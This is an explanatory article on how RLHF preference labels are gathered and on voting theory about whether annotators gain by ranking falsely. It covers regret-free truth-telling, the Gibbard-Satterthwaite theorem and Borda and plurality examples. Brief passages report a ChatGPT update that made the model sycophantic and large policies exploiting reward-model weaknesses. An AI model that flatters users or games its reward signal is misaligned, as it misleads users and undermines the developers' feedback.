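# Regret-free voting rules and honest preference labels for reward models

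## How annotators' rankings become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements about which outputs are better. Developers use it mainly for language models, the systems behind chatbots, and mainly to improve qualities that no program can check, such as clarity or tone. People called annotators compare responses that a language model has written. A reward model learns to predict their comparisons and gives each response a score. The developers then train the language model, called the policy in this role, to write responses with high scores.

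Training a reward model on annotators' rankings resembles an election, in that a fixed procedure combines many people's rankings into one result that applies to everyone. Economists have known since the 1970s that almost every such procedure sometimes gives a voter reason to rank falsely, and an annotator who cares how the finished model behaves is in much the same position. Economists have also defined weaker standards of honesty that a procedure might still meet. One of these, regret-free truth-telling, might be a way to keep preference labels (annotators' records that one response is better than another) honest.

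### From one prompt to a trained policy

Suppose a user writes, "My landlord has kept my deposit. What can I do?" The developers have the language model answer four times, and the responses differ because the model picks its words partly by chance. One bluntly tells the user to write a letter, then go to small-claims court. Another contains the letter itself, ready to send. A third is long and full of caveats about local law, and the fourth refuses to help and recommends a lawyer. An annotator reads the responses and ranks them from best to worst: the letter, the blunt answer, the one with caveats, and the refusal.

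OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 hired contractors rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, then split each ranking into pairs. Ranking $K$ responses gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so the four answers about the deposit yield six preference labels (letter over blunt, letter over caveats, and so on down to caveats over refusal), while nine responses yield 36. Labels from one ranking overlap heavily. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into a single pool, its reward model overfitted after one pass, meaning it fitted the training examples too closely to predict new ones well. Keeping the pairs from each prompt together in one training step prevented the overfitting.

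The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number, $r(x,y)$. To connect such numbers with labels, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Here $P(y_w \succ y_l)$ is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ as an answer to the prompt, $d$ is $y_w$'s score minus $y_l$'s score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

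Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters, $\theta$, until the labels that annotators gave come out as probable as possible. Ouyang and colleagues minimised this loss, averaged over prompts and labelled pairs:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

When annotators disagree, every label affects the scores the formula produces, including a false one. Suppose ten annotators compare the letter with the blunt answer and seven prefer the letter. If the model had nothing else to fit, the letter's best-fitting lead would be $\ln(7/3)$, about 0.85. If one of the other three switched sides, the lead would rise to $\ln 4$, about 1.39. That switch would not change the result of a majority vote, because the letter wins either way.

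Last comes the policy. It writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise is the score minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

$\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to a response, and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the same model before this stage. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from $\pi_{\text{start}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. Without the penalty, the policy tends to drift towards odd responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

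As *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes, some developers have several annotators judge the same responses, then merge their judgements, for instance by majority, before fitting the reward model. When only one person judges each item, developers skip this step, and the fitting itself has to reconcile disagreements between annotators. Direct preference optimization, a popular variant, trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model.

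### How developers collect preferences now

Pairwise comparisons have mostly replaced long rankings. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a course lecture, reports that almost everyone now trains on pairs and records only which response was "chosen" and which was "rejected", even where annotators gave finer grades. Rankings are still sometimes used. In August 2025 OpenAI had each participant rank four responses by personal preference, but the purpose was to compare public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

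NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of paid labelling. Two contractors recruited more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, who made over 40,000 comparisons. Three to five people judged each pair of responses independently. They chose one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked both responses invalid. The team kept the three grades that agreed most, averaged them and rounded the result. It discarded an item if those three grades still differed by more than two points or if any annotator had marked both responses invalid, and it left ties out of reward-model training. Agreement in the finished dataset is very high, partly because this filtering removed much of the dissent.

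Other projects rely on a single opinion per item. *ResponseRank* (2025) started from a dataset with four annotations for every comparison and drew one at random to imitate typical RLHF data collection. Collecting several opinions does not guarantee a clear answer either. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that human graders differed on about 20–30% of items in a sample of the preference data behind Apple's models, and that most of the disputed prompts were subjective, difficult or obscure. The InstructGPT contractors had agreed about 73% of the time, so the level of disagreement seems to have changed little in three years.

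Users supply labels too. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI suspected that this change, combined with others, had helped make the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA combined the HelpSteer3 labels and synthetic safety examples with some votes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots.

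NVIDIA used this mixture to train a generative reward model, which is a language model that reasons in words about two responses before it scores and ranks them. Such AI judges now make most of the comparisons in the pipelines that developers have described. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the judge compares every pair among the policy's responses to a prompt, so sixteen responses would make 120 comparisons with no annotator involved. The judge still learns from labels that people supply, and NVIDIA was gathering new preference data for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which appeared in October. The Chinese company DeepSeek has gone further. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it gave up conventional reward models, had the policy itself judge responses against written rubrics, and needed "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

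NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger policies exploit a reward model's weaknesses more often, and that AI judges with reasoning ability reduce the problem without removing it. The shift to AI judges gives fewer people a chance to influence the model with dishonest labels, but each remaining human label affects a great many automatic comparisons. It also means that theorems about Bradley-Terry reward models describe only part of current practice. It is hard to tell how large a part, because few companies publish both their human preference data and their methods. Lambert calls this the most opaque part of the process.

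### Why an annotator might label falsely

Ruth is one of five annotators who rank the four answers about the deposit. She wants chatbots to be short and direct, so her honest ranking puts the blunt answer first, followed by the letter, the caveats and the refusal. One colleague agrees with her. The other three would put the letter first and the blunt answer second, with the rest in the same order. Across the five honest rankings, the letter wins 13 pairwise comparisons and the blunt answer wins 12. A policy that learned from these labels would lean towards ready-made letters.

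Ruth can guess this, so she instead submits the ranking blunt, caveats, refusal, letter. The letter's total drops to 11, and the blunt answer leads with 12. Her label comparing those two answers is honest, since she does prefer the blunt answer to the letter. Her two false labels place the letter below the caveats and below the refusal, so the training data now include a claim nobody believes, that refusing to help is better than a usable letter. If all five annotators push their main rival to the bottom, the caveats win with 10 points, ahead of the letter with 9, the blunt answer with 6 and the refusal with 5, even though every annotator's honest ranking puts the caveats third.

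Ruth would still be tempted to misreport when comparing pairs, since she could mislabel the letter whenever it appears beside the caveats. Under the HelpSteer3 procedure, she could also remove an item from the data on her own by marking both responses as invalid. Quality checks limit such behaviour, but they work best against labels that look careless or extreme.

It is unclear whether many annotators resemble Ruth. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, lists strategic annotation among the reasons labels may fail to reveal preferences, but only as a possibility, and it cites no cases. Paid workers may care about little beyond the wage, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that many labels reflect any settled preference. An annotator's influence also depends on how many others there are. One of 40 contractors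 supplies a fortieth of the labels on average, but one of 6,400 supplies so few that lying would hardly be worth the effort unless many people lied in the same direction.

Coyne distinguishes between annotators who stand in for the developers' own judgement, annotators who give evidence about some fact or about public opinion, and annotators who have authority as representatives of the population. Annotators who stand in for the developers should not promote a style they happen to favour, and the developers can check the labels against their own answers. They can't check representatives this way, because they are trying to collect the representatives' own preferences. The questions that suit representatives, such as whether the system should be able to produce a given output, also draw attention to the consequences of the label, which encourages strategic thinking. So the more say developers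 give the public over a model, the more they need a procedure in which annotators don't lose by answering honestly.

### Voting rules and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

A voting rule is a function that takes everyone's ranking of the alternatives and returns one winner. Under plurality, the alternative with the most first places wins. The Borda count uses the whole ranking. With $m$ alternatives, a first place earns $m-1$ points, a second place $m-2$, and so on down to zero for the last. An alternative thus earns one point for each alternative ranked below it on a ballot, so the Borda count is the same as the count of pairwise wins in Ruth's story. The Borda count matters for reward models because a Bradley-Terry model fit to pooled comparisons ranks responses, under suitable conditions, by their Borda scores.

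The choice of rule can decide the result. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three alternatives:

| Voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

Plurality elects B, with 9 first places against 8 for A and 6 for C. The Borda count elects C, with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Under either rule, a voter here can get a better result by casting a false ballot. Ties go to the earlier letter of the alphabet. Under plurality, if one of the four voters who rank C, A, B names A first, A and B tie at 9 and A wins, which this voter prefers to B winning. Under the Borda count, if one of the nine voters who rank B, C, A moves C to the bottom, C falls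 to 24, tying with B, and B wins.

A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. Let $f$ be the rule, $\succ_i$ voter $i$'s true ranking and $\succ_{-i}$ the other voters' ballots. For every voter, true ranking, set of other ballots and misreport $\succ_i'$, the honest result $f(\succ_i,\succ_{-i})$ must be either the same as $f(\succ_i',\succ_{-i})$ or better according to $\succ_i$. Under such a rule, Ruth would not need to guess what her colleagues think.

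The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that a strategy-proof voting rule must be a dictatorship if it accepts every possible ranking from every voter, always returns exactly one winner without using chance, and has at least three possible winners. In a dictatorship, one fixed voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins, whatever the others report.

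Relaxing any one of these conditions may make a strategy-proof rule possible. A rule that must accept every ranking cannot assume any pattern in people's tastes. If developers knew that each annotator had an ideal response length and liked responses less the further they were from it, they could choose the median of the ideal lengths, and nobody could gain by misreporting. The Stanford chapter calls these single-peaked preferences. Excluding chance matters because a rule that picks one voter at random and follows that person's first choice is strategy-proof, although its results may vary widely from draw to draw.

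A simple majority vote between two alternatives is strategy-proof, and annotators mostly see two responses at a time. But an annotator like Ruth compares the pair in order to influence the finished model. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the alternatives in AI training could be all possible responses to a prompt, or even all possible settings of the model's parameters. Either way, there are far more than three alternatives, so the requirement of three possible winners would be met.

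The theorem does not address how often a false ballot helps the voter, or whether the voter could know that it would. Strategy-proofness has to hold against every combination of other ballots, as if the voter had seen them all, which Ruth had not. Suppose her four colleagues had placed the blunt answer third and split evenly over whether the letter or the caveats should come first. Her false ranking would then have made the caveats win by 12 to 10, whereas an honest one would have secured the letter, which she prefers. A weaker standard, regret-free truth-telling, takes this ignorance into account. It requires that an honest voter who learns the winner, and nothing more about the other ballots, never finds a different ballot that would have done at least as well in every case still possible and better in some. Could a rule that meets only this weaker standard keep annotators honest?

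## What regret-free truth-telling means, and why it adds nothing when only first choices count

Some voting rules satisfy regret-free truth-telling without being strategy-proof. But for rules that depend only on each voter's first choice, the two requirements are equivalent. Developers who ask annotators only to name the best of several responses therefore gain nothing by settling for regret-free truth-telling, the weaker requirement.

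### Where the idea comes from

The standard began in the study of matching markets, such as those that assign doctors to hospitals or pupils to schools. Many of these markets use deferred acceptance. One side makes offers, the other side holds on to the best offer so far, and anyone whose offer is rejected tries the next name on their list, until nobody has an offer left to make. Some participants could do better by lying about their preferences, yet the procedure has been very successful in practice. In a doctoral thesis, Fernandez (2018) explained this success by arguing that participants rarely know enough about one another to lie safely, so those who want to avoid regret do best to be honest. In *Deferred Acceptance and regret-free truth-telling*, Fernandez adds that among the procedures called quantile-stable mechanisms, only deferred acceptance gives participants this reason to be honest.

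Chen and Möller (2024), in *Regret-free truth-telling in school choice with consent*, proved that a school-assignment procedure meets the same standard although it is not strategy-proof. Their result depends on an assumption about the feedback students receive. According to the slides for an earlier version, *Regret Free Truth Telling In School Choice with Consent* (2022), students see features of the final matching and the schools' cutoffs, but little about other students' scores and preferences. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fernandez (2023), in *Regret-free truth-telling voting rules*, applied the standard to voting and assumed that the feedback is the winner, which is natural in an election.

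### The definition

After seeing the winner, a voter who knows the voting rule can narrow down the others' ballots to the combinations that, together with the voter's own ballot, produce that winner. The voter regrets voting honestly if a different ballot would have given them a better result in at least one of these cases and a worse result in none.

The formal definition puts this the other way round. A rule $f$ is regret-free truth-telling if it meets a condition for every voter $i$, every true ranking $\succ_i$, every set of other ballots $\succ_{-i}$ and every misreport $\succ_i'$. Suppose the misreport would have produced a winner that the voter prefers:

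$$f(\succ_i',\succ_{-i}) \;\succ_i\; f(\succ_i,\succ_{-i})$$

Then there must be another set of ballots, $\succ_{-i}^*$, for which

$$f(\succ_i,\succ_{-i}^*) = f(\succ_i,\succ_{-i}) \quad\text{and}\quad f(\succ_i,\succ_{-i}^*) \;\succ_i\; f(\succ_i',\succ_{-i}^*)$$

The equality means that an honest voter would see the same winner in both situations and so could not tell them apart. The condition to its right means that the lie would have backfired in the second situation. So whenever a lie could have helped, the voter must also have reason to think the same lie could have hurt.

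This definition of regret does not use probabilities. If a misreport would have helped in a thousand of the possible cases and hurt in one, the voter has no regret. A voter may regret an honest ballot even if, unknown to them, no ballot of theirs could have changed the winner given how the others voted.

Every strategy-proof rule is regret-free, because under such a rule no misreport ever produces a better winner and there is nothing to check.

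### Three annotators name the best response

Ruth, the annotator who likes short and direct answers, and two of her colleagues each vote for the best of three responses to the question about the deposit: the one with caveats (*a*), the one with a ready-made letter (*b*) and the blunt one (*c*). The response with the most votes wins, and ties go to whichever tied response comes first in the order *a*, *b*, *c*. Ruth's true ranking is *c*, *b*, *a*. She votes for *c*, one colleague votes for *a* and the other for *b*, so *a*, the response she likes least, wins on the tie-break.

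| Colleagues' votes | Winner if Ruth votes *c* (honest) | Winner if Ruth votes *b* (false) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* and *a* | *a* | *a* |
| *a* and *b* | *a* | *b* |
| *b* and *b* | *b* | *b* |
| *a* and *c* | *c* | *a* |
| *b* and *c* | *c* | *b* |
| *c* and *c* | *c* | *c* |

Ruth doesn't know how her colleagues voted, but she knows that she voted for *c* and that *a* won. This leaves only the top two rows. If both colleagues voted for *a*, a vote for *b* would have changed nothing. If they split between *a* and *b*, it would have elected *b*, which she prefers to *a*. Voting for *b* would have given her a worse result in two other rows, but she can rule those out because her honest vote would have elected *c* in both. She therefore regrets her honest vote, so plurality is not regret-free.

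An annotator who ranked the responses *c*, *a*, *b* would not regret voting honestly after the same win for *a*. A false vote for *b* might have elected their least favourite response, and a vote for *a* could not have improved the result. Under this rule, with three voters and three responses, annotators regret honesty only when their last choice wins. The general proof relies on annotators in that position.

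### Why a regret-free rule that is tops-only must be strategy-proof

A rule is tops-only if the winner never changes when voters reorder their ballots below first place. Plurality is tops-only once it has a fixed order for breaking ties. Arribillaga and colleagues proved that every regret-free tops-only rule is also strategy-proof. They did this by showing that if a tops-only rule isn't strategy-proof, some voter regrets being honest.

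1. Since the rule isn't strategy-proof, some voter with true ranking $\succ_i$ can gain by lying. Call the honest winner $w$. Against the same ballots from everyone else, the misreport $\succ_i'$ elects a response $v$ that this voter prefers to $w$. It follows that $w$ is not the voter's first choice.
2. Write down a new ranking, $\tilde\succ_i$, with the same first choice as $\succ_i$ but with $w$ at the very bottom.
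3. Consider a voter whose true ranking is $\tilde\succ_i$. The rule depends only on first choices, so an honest ballot from this voter has exactly the same effect as $\succ_i$ had. Against the same other ballots, $w$ wins.
4. This voter would also have gained from submitting $\succ_i'$. That ballot elects $v$, and the voter prefers anything to $w$.
5. Now take any other set of ballots for which the voter's honesty elects $w$. Submitting $\succ_i'$ might elect $w$ again or might elect something else, but it cannot elect anything worse, because nothing is worse.
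6. So a voter who ranks honestly and sees $w$ win knows that $\succ_i'$ could have helped and could not have hurt. The rule is not regret-free.

The voter who ends up with regret may not be the one from the first step, who might have run some risk by lying. But a regret-free rule must protect voters with every possible ranking from regret, and a tops-only rule treats these two voters the same. Under a rule that takes account of lower places, moving $w$ to the bottom of a ballot might stop $w$ from winning. The third step would then fail, so rules that use full rankings can sometimes be regret-free.

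The proof also needs the rule to accept every ranking. For instance, if developers could be sure that all annotators would put the refusal last, nobody could have the ranking in the second step unless $w$ was the refusal.

### With two responses, and with more

When there are only two alternatives, a first choice is a complete ranking, so every rule is tops-only. Arribillaga and colleagues conclude that the regret-free rules for two alternatives are exactly the extended majority rules, which Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 to be the strategy-proof ones. Such a rule has a list of winning groups for one of the two responses, and that response wins if its supporters form a group on the list. Adding a supporter to a winning group must give another winning group. With five annotators, the list could contain every group of three or more, which is simple majority. It could also contain only groups of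 four or five, so that the other response needs only two votes to win, or only groups that include a particular senior annotator. It could not contain just the groups with an odd number of members, because then a supporter could help a response by voting against it.

If there are three or more alternatives and each can win under some set of ballots, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies, so the only regret-free tops-only rules are dictatorships. Plurality therefore fails, as would any other such rule that combines several people's first choices into one winner without using chance. Picking one annotator at random does keep people honest, but it already meets the stricter standard of strategy-proofness.

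Many projects collect a single opinion per prompt, which makes the annotator a dictator for that prompt. An annotator who cared about nothing else would answer honestly. But the reward model generalises from everyone's answers, so no annotator dictates what it learns. A majority vote on each pair of responses likewise keeps annotators honest only if they care about nothing beyond that pair.

These results apply when each annotator makes one choice from the full set of responses. If annotators also chose the best response from several smaller sets, their answers would reveal more of their rankings, as pairwise comparisons do. A rule that used this extra information would no longer be tops-only.

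### When annotators see less than the winner, or more

Annotators often know less than which option won. After submitting their labels, they may never learn which response the trained policy came to favour. Reijngoud and Endriss (2012), in *Voter Response to Iterated Poll Information*, studied how limited information affects voters' honesty. In their model, voters see a poll before the vote that gives some information about everyone's intended ballots. A voter has an incentive to lie if, given the poll results, some false ballot could help them and could not hurt them.

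Arribillaga and colleagues note that if the poll reveals only the winner, a rule that gives nobody such an incentive is a regret-free rule. The condition is the same whether the voter looks back at a result or ahead to one. Looking ahead may suit annotation better, since developers train new models repeatedly. An annotator who has used the current chatbot has a fair idea of which style is winning and can act on it in the next round of labels.

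Scoring rules give each alternative points for its place on each ballot. Reijngoud and Endriss proved that, with at least three alternatives, at least four voters and a fixed order for ties, every scoring rule that gives more points for first place than for second is open to safe manipulation by a voter who knows only the winner. These rules include plurality and the Borda count. Arribillaga and colleagues extended the result to three voters. The veto rule, which picks the alternative that the fewest voters rank last, is immune if there are at least $2m-2$ voters for $m$ alternatives. In *Strategic Voting with Incomplete Information*, Endriss, Obraztsova and colleagues (2016) added three more kinds of rule to those that fail, including $k$-approval, under which each voter approves their $k$ favourites. Arribillaga and colleagues later found a gap in the approval part of the proof. It assumes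 that the winner can be an alternative that some voter ranks well below their approved ones, which is impossible if there are so few voters that some alternative always has everyone's approval.

Reijngoud and Endriss proved that when voters learn nothing about the other votes, every scoring rule, including plurality, is immune to manipulation if there are at least $2m-2$ voters. For four responses that means six annotators, whereas an earlier proof by Vincent Conitzer and co-authors required twelve. The table of votes above shows why withholding information helps. If Ruth hasn't seen the winner, she can't rule out the rows in which her colleagues vote for *a* and *c* or for *b* and *c*, and in those rows a false vote for *b* loses her the blunt answer. Her group of three is one short of the number the theorem requires, but the table shows that the result holds for her too. Developers who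 ask only for the best response can therefore prevent manipulation by keeping the votes and the winner secret, which they could not do by choosing a different rule.

However, they get it only from annotators who have no idea what the others think. Say Ruth values the blunt answer at 1, the letter at ½ and the caveats at 0. Without having seen a poll or result, she guesses that each colleague, independently, has a 45% chance of voting for the caveats, a 45% chance of voting for the letter and a 10% chance of voting for the blunt answer. If she falsely votes for the letter, she gains half a point when her colleagues split between the caveats and the letter, which has a probability of 40.5%. She loses a full point when they split between the caveats and the blunt answer, and half a point when they split between the letter and the blunt answer, each with a probability of 9%. On average, lying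 gains her about 0.07 points.

Economists usually model voters as having beliefs about how others will vote. In the model of Myatt (2007), voters receive only private and imprecise signals about how popular the candidates are, and some, but not all, still abandon their favourite in equilibrium. A rule that is immune to manipulation only when voters have no information about other votes therefore offers a weak guarantee for annotators who have worked with the same colleagues or read public arguments about how chatbots should behave.

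Reijngoud and Endriss proved that a rule which voters can safely manipulate with some information remains open to manipulation when they have more. If developers published the total score of each response, every non-dictatorial scoring rule under which each of three or more alternatives can win, including the veto rule, would be open to safe manipulation. A voter could subtract their own ballot from the totals and calculate the winner for any other ballot they might have cast, as the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem assumes they can. An annotation project that relied on a regret-free rule would therefore have to keep its tallies secret.

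Plurality can do better when feedback doesn't identify the winner. With more than ten voters, it is immune to manipulation if they learn only which alternative a majority prefers in each pair. The equivalence for tops-only rules therefore assumes that voters see who won.

All of these results also assume that voters know the rule. *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2019) sets out to relax this assumption. Annotators may well not know how developers combine their labels. An annotator who can't tell whether a second place counts will find it harder to be sure that a lie is safe, but may also lie because of a mistaken guess.

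### Manipulations that are easy to spot

Another way to weaken strategy-proofness does distinguish between tops-only rules. In 2020, the economists Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill proposed that designers should worry about obvious manipulations, which people can recognise from the range of possible results alone. A misreport is obvious if its best possible result is better than the best from honesty, or if its worst possible result is better than the worst from honesty. A rule without such misreports is called not obviously manipulable.

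Aziz and Lam (2021) applied this standard to voting in *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* and found that plurality meets it. With three or more voters, a response that everyone else names wins whatever Ruth does. Any response can therefore win after any vote of hers, so no lie changes the best or worst possible outcome. Her false vote for the letter is a manipulation, but not an obvious one in this sense.

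Under a tops-only rule, a voter can veto a response if they can cast a ballot that guarantees it won't win. The veto is strong if every ballot that doesn't put the response first guarantees this. Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2022) show in *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* that a tops-only rule is not obviously manipulable if and only if every veto is strong. Otherwise, some people could rule out the response they most dislike only by lying about their first choice.

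Suppose three annotators each name an ideal length for answers on a scale from 1 to 5, and the rule takes the median of their three numbers and two fixed 3s. An annotator whose favourite is 1 but who detests 2 has an obvious manipulation, because naming 3 guarantees 3, while honestly naming 1 could result in 2. If the designers replace the fixed 3s with a 1 and a 5, the rule becomes the ordinary median of the annotators' numbers. Nobody can then veto a length, and the rule has no obvious manipulations. If annotators may rank the lengths in any order, both rules fail regret-free truth-telling, so that test does not distinguish them.

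A rule can also pass even though many voters would regret being honest. Arribillaga and Bonifacio give the example of a rule that keeps a default unless everyone names the same alternative. If the default is the answer with caveats and Ruth votes honestly, her best possible result is the blunt answer and her worst is the default. If she names the letter instead, her worst result is the same and her best is less good, so this lie is not obvious. But when she votes honestly and sees the default win, she knows that naming the letter could not have hurt and would have helped if both her colleagues named it.

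Passing this test may not mean much for voting. Ikeda (2026), in *Worst-case Strategy-proofness*, calls it too weak because plurality and the Borda count both pass, yet voters manipulate both in practice. Ikeda instead requires honesty to be the best response to any set of ballots that would give the honest voter their worst possible result. For tops-only rules, this standard is also equivalent to full strategy-proofness. The two standards have different motivations, but both proofs move the winner to the bottom of a ballot.

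Aziz and Lam's standard is not stronger than immunity for voters who know nothing, although they remark that it is. Reijngoud and Endriss had already constructed a counterexample with four voters and three alternatives. Their rule elects the alternative that beats each of the others by a majority or, if there is none, whatever the first voter ranks last. The first voter can safely lie about which alternative is last, even with no information. Yet the rule passes Aziz and Lam's test, because every alternative can still win whichever ballot that voter submits. The rule is absurd, but it shows that a misreport can be free of risk without being obvious in Troyan and Morrill's sense.

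Plurality's good result also depends on annotators acting alone. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, considered groups whose members know one another's preferences and can agree on their ballots. With three or more alternatives, dictatorships are the only tops-only rules that such groups cannot obviously manipulate. Under plurality, an obvious manipulation requires at least half the voters, so two are enough in Ruth's group of three. Suppose a colleague ranks the letter first, the blunt answer second and the caveats last. If both vote honestly, the caveats may win. If Ruth also votes for the letter, it is certain to win, and both prefer it to the caveats. In a team of 40 contractors, 20 would have to coordinate. They are unlikely to do so by conspiracy, but they could if they discussed the task in a shared forum.

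### Other meanings of regret

"Regret-free" means only that every alternative to the honest ballot would have carried some risk. An honest voter may still feel regret in other senses, and people who care about those may still lie.

The veto rule, for example, is regret-free for three voters and three alternatives. Ruth and her two colleagues each veto one response, and the response with the fewest vetoes wins. Ties now go to the letter first, then the blunt answer, then the caveats. Ruth still prefers the blunt answer to the letter and the letter to the caveats, so if she votes honestly, she vetoes the caveats.

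| Colleagues' vetoes | Winner if Ruth vetoes the caveats (honest) | Winner if Ruth vetoes the letter (false) |
|---|---|---|
| letter, letter | blunt | blunt |
| letter, blunt | letter | caveats |
| letter, caveats | blunt | blunt |
| blunt, blunt | letter | caveats |
| blunt, caveats | letter | letter |
| caveats, caveats | letter | blunt |

If Ruth is honest and sees the letter win, four rows remain possible. The false veto would have helped her in one of them, where both colleagues vetoed the caveats, and hurt her in two. Vetoing the blunt answer would never have helped. She therefore has no regret under the definition.

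Decision theorists also use "regret" for a quantity. Given what the others do, the regret of a choice is the gap between its result and the best result that was available. The minimax regret rule is to pick the choice whose largest regret is smallest. *Iterated Regret Minimization* (2008) applies this idea to mechanism design, counting a mechanism as truthful if honesty is the only strategy that minimises regret. Honesty always has zero regret under a strategy-proof rule, but not under one that is merely regret-free, so the size of the gaps then matters. Suppose Ruth values the blunt answer at 10, the letter at 2 and the caveats at 0. The largest regret of her honest veto is 8, when both colleagues veto the caveats and she gets the letter instead of the blunt answer. The largest regret of the false veto is only 2, when she gets the caveats instead of the letter. If she follows minimax regret,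 she will lie. If she valued the letter at 8, the two figures would swap and she would be honest. Her ranking is the same either way, so a voting rule cannot distinguish the two cases.

Psychologists and behavioural economists use "regret" differently, to mean an unpleasant feeling that people expect and try to avoid. Arribillaga and colleagues cite evidence that anticipated regret influences decisions, but the feeling presumably depends on how likely people think it is that they chose badly. Suppose Ruth values the letter at 8, so that minimax regret favours honesty, and believes that each colleague has an 80% chance of vetoing the caveats, a 10% chance of vetoing the letter and a 10% chance of vetoing the blunt answer. Her expected regret is 1.28 if she is honest and 0.24 if she lies. If she votes honestly and the letter wins, she will think there is a 77% chance that the lie would have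 got her the blunt answer. The rule is still regret-free, because she can't rule out the cases in which the lie would have backfired, however unlikely she thinks they are.

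## Which voting rules on full rankings leave honest voters without regret

Only a rule that depends on more than voters' first choices can be regret-free without being strategy-proof. Arribillaga and colleagues searched for such rules among three families, the maxmin, scoring and Condorcet rules. The maxmin rule and the veto rule are regret-free if there are enough voters relative to the number of alternatives. Most of the better-known rules are not, including the Borda count, the rule most closely related to reward models.

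### When a voter's last choice wins

Most of the failures have the same cause as in the proof about tops-only rules. A voter whose last choice wins cannot end up worse off by changing the result, so a regret-free rule must leave that voter unable to change it.

Ruth and her colleagues Omar and Lena rank three answers to the question about the deposit. Ruth's order is blunt, letter, caveats. Omar's is caveats, blunt, letter, and Lena's is letter, caveats, blunt. Ties go to the caveats first, then the letter, then the blunt answer. Under the Borda count each answer earns 3 points, so the caveats, which Ruth ranked last, win on the tie-break. Ruth regrets her honest ranking because, if she had swapped her top two, the letter would have won with 4 points against 3 for the caveats and 2 for the blunt answer.

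With a different tie-break, another voter would instead have regretted voting honestly. Each response is last on one of the three ballots, and the voter who ranks the winner last could have elected their second choice by ranking it first.

The same swap works under any scoring rule that gives more points for first place than for second. If the three places are worth $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ points, every response starts with $s_1+s_2+s_3$. After Ruth's swap the letter has $2s_1+s_3$, which puts it ahead of the caveats by $s_1-s_2$. Such rules include plurality and the Dowdall rule, which gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on. The veto rule gives first and second place the same score, so Ruth's swap would change nothing.

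Like plurality and the Borda count, the Dowdall rule can leave honest voters with regret whenever there are more than two voters and at least three alternatives. Theorems by Ikeda lead to the same conclusion for every method of breaking ties. They show that under these three rules, some voter facing their worst possible result can always do better by lying. With three or more voters, anyone's last choice can win, so the worst possible result is the last choice, and a voter who can escape it by lying has regret. Two voters are a special case because plurality can then become a dictatorship, since a voter who settles every tie always gets their favourite.

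### Condorcet rules

A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other alternative in a head-to-head majority vote. A Condorcet rule elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and Condorcet rules differ in how they choose when there isn't.

Ruth, Omar and Lena have no Condorcet winner. Majorities prefer the blunt answer to the letter, the letter to the caveats, and the caveats to the blunt answer. If the rule picks the caveats, Ruth can swap her top two. The letter then beats both rivals two to one, so every Condorcet rule must elect it. If the rule picks another response, Omar or Lena can do the same. Adding pairs of annotators with exactly opposite rankings doesn't change any majority, so no Condorcet rule is regret-free with three responses and any odd number of annotators, three or more.

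For larger elections, Arribillaga and colleagues proved that Condorcet rules can leave honest voters with regret if they meet a mild monotonicity condition, which restricts how the winner can respond to changes in the ballots. Successive elimination doesn't meet the condition, but it can also leave honest voters with regret. It holds a majority vote between two alternatives, then between the winner and the next alternative, until all have been considered. If the three annotators first choose between the caveats and the letter, the letter wins and then loses to the blunt answer, which is Lena's last choice. If Lena had voted for the caveats in the first round, they would have won that round and then beaten the blunt answer.

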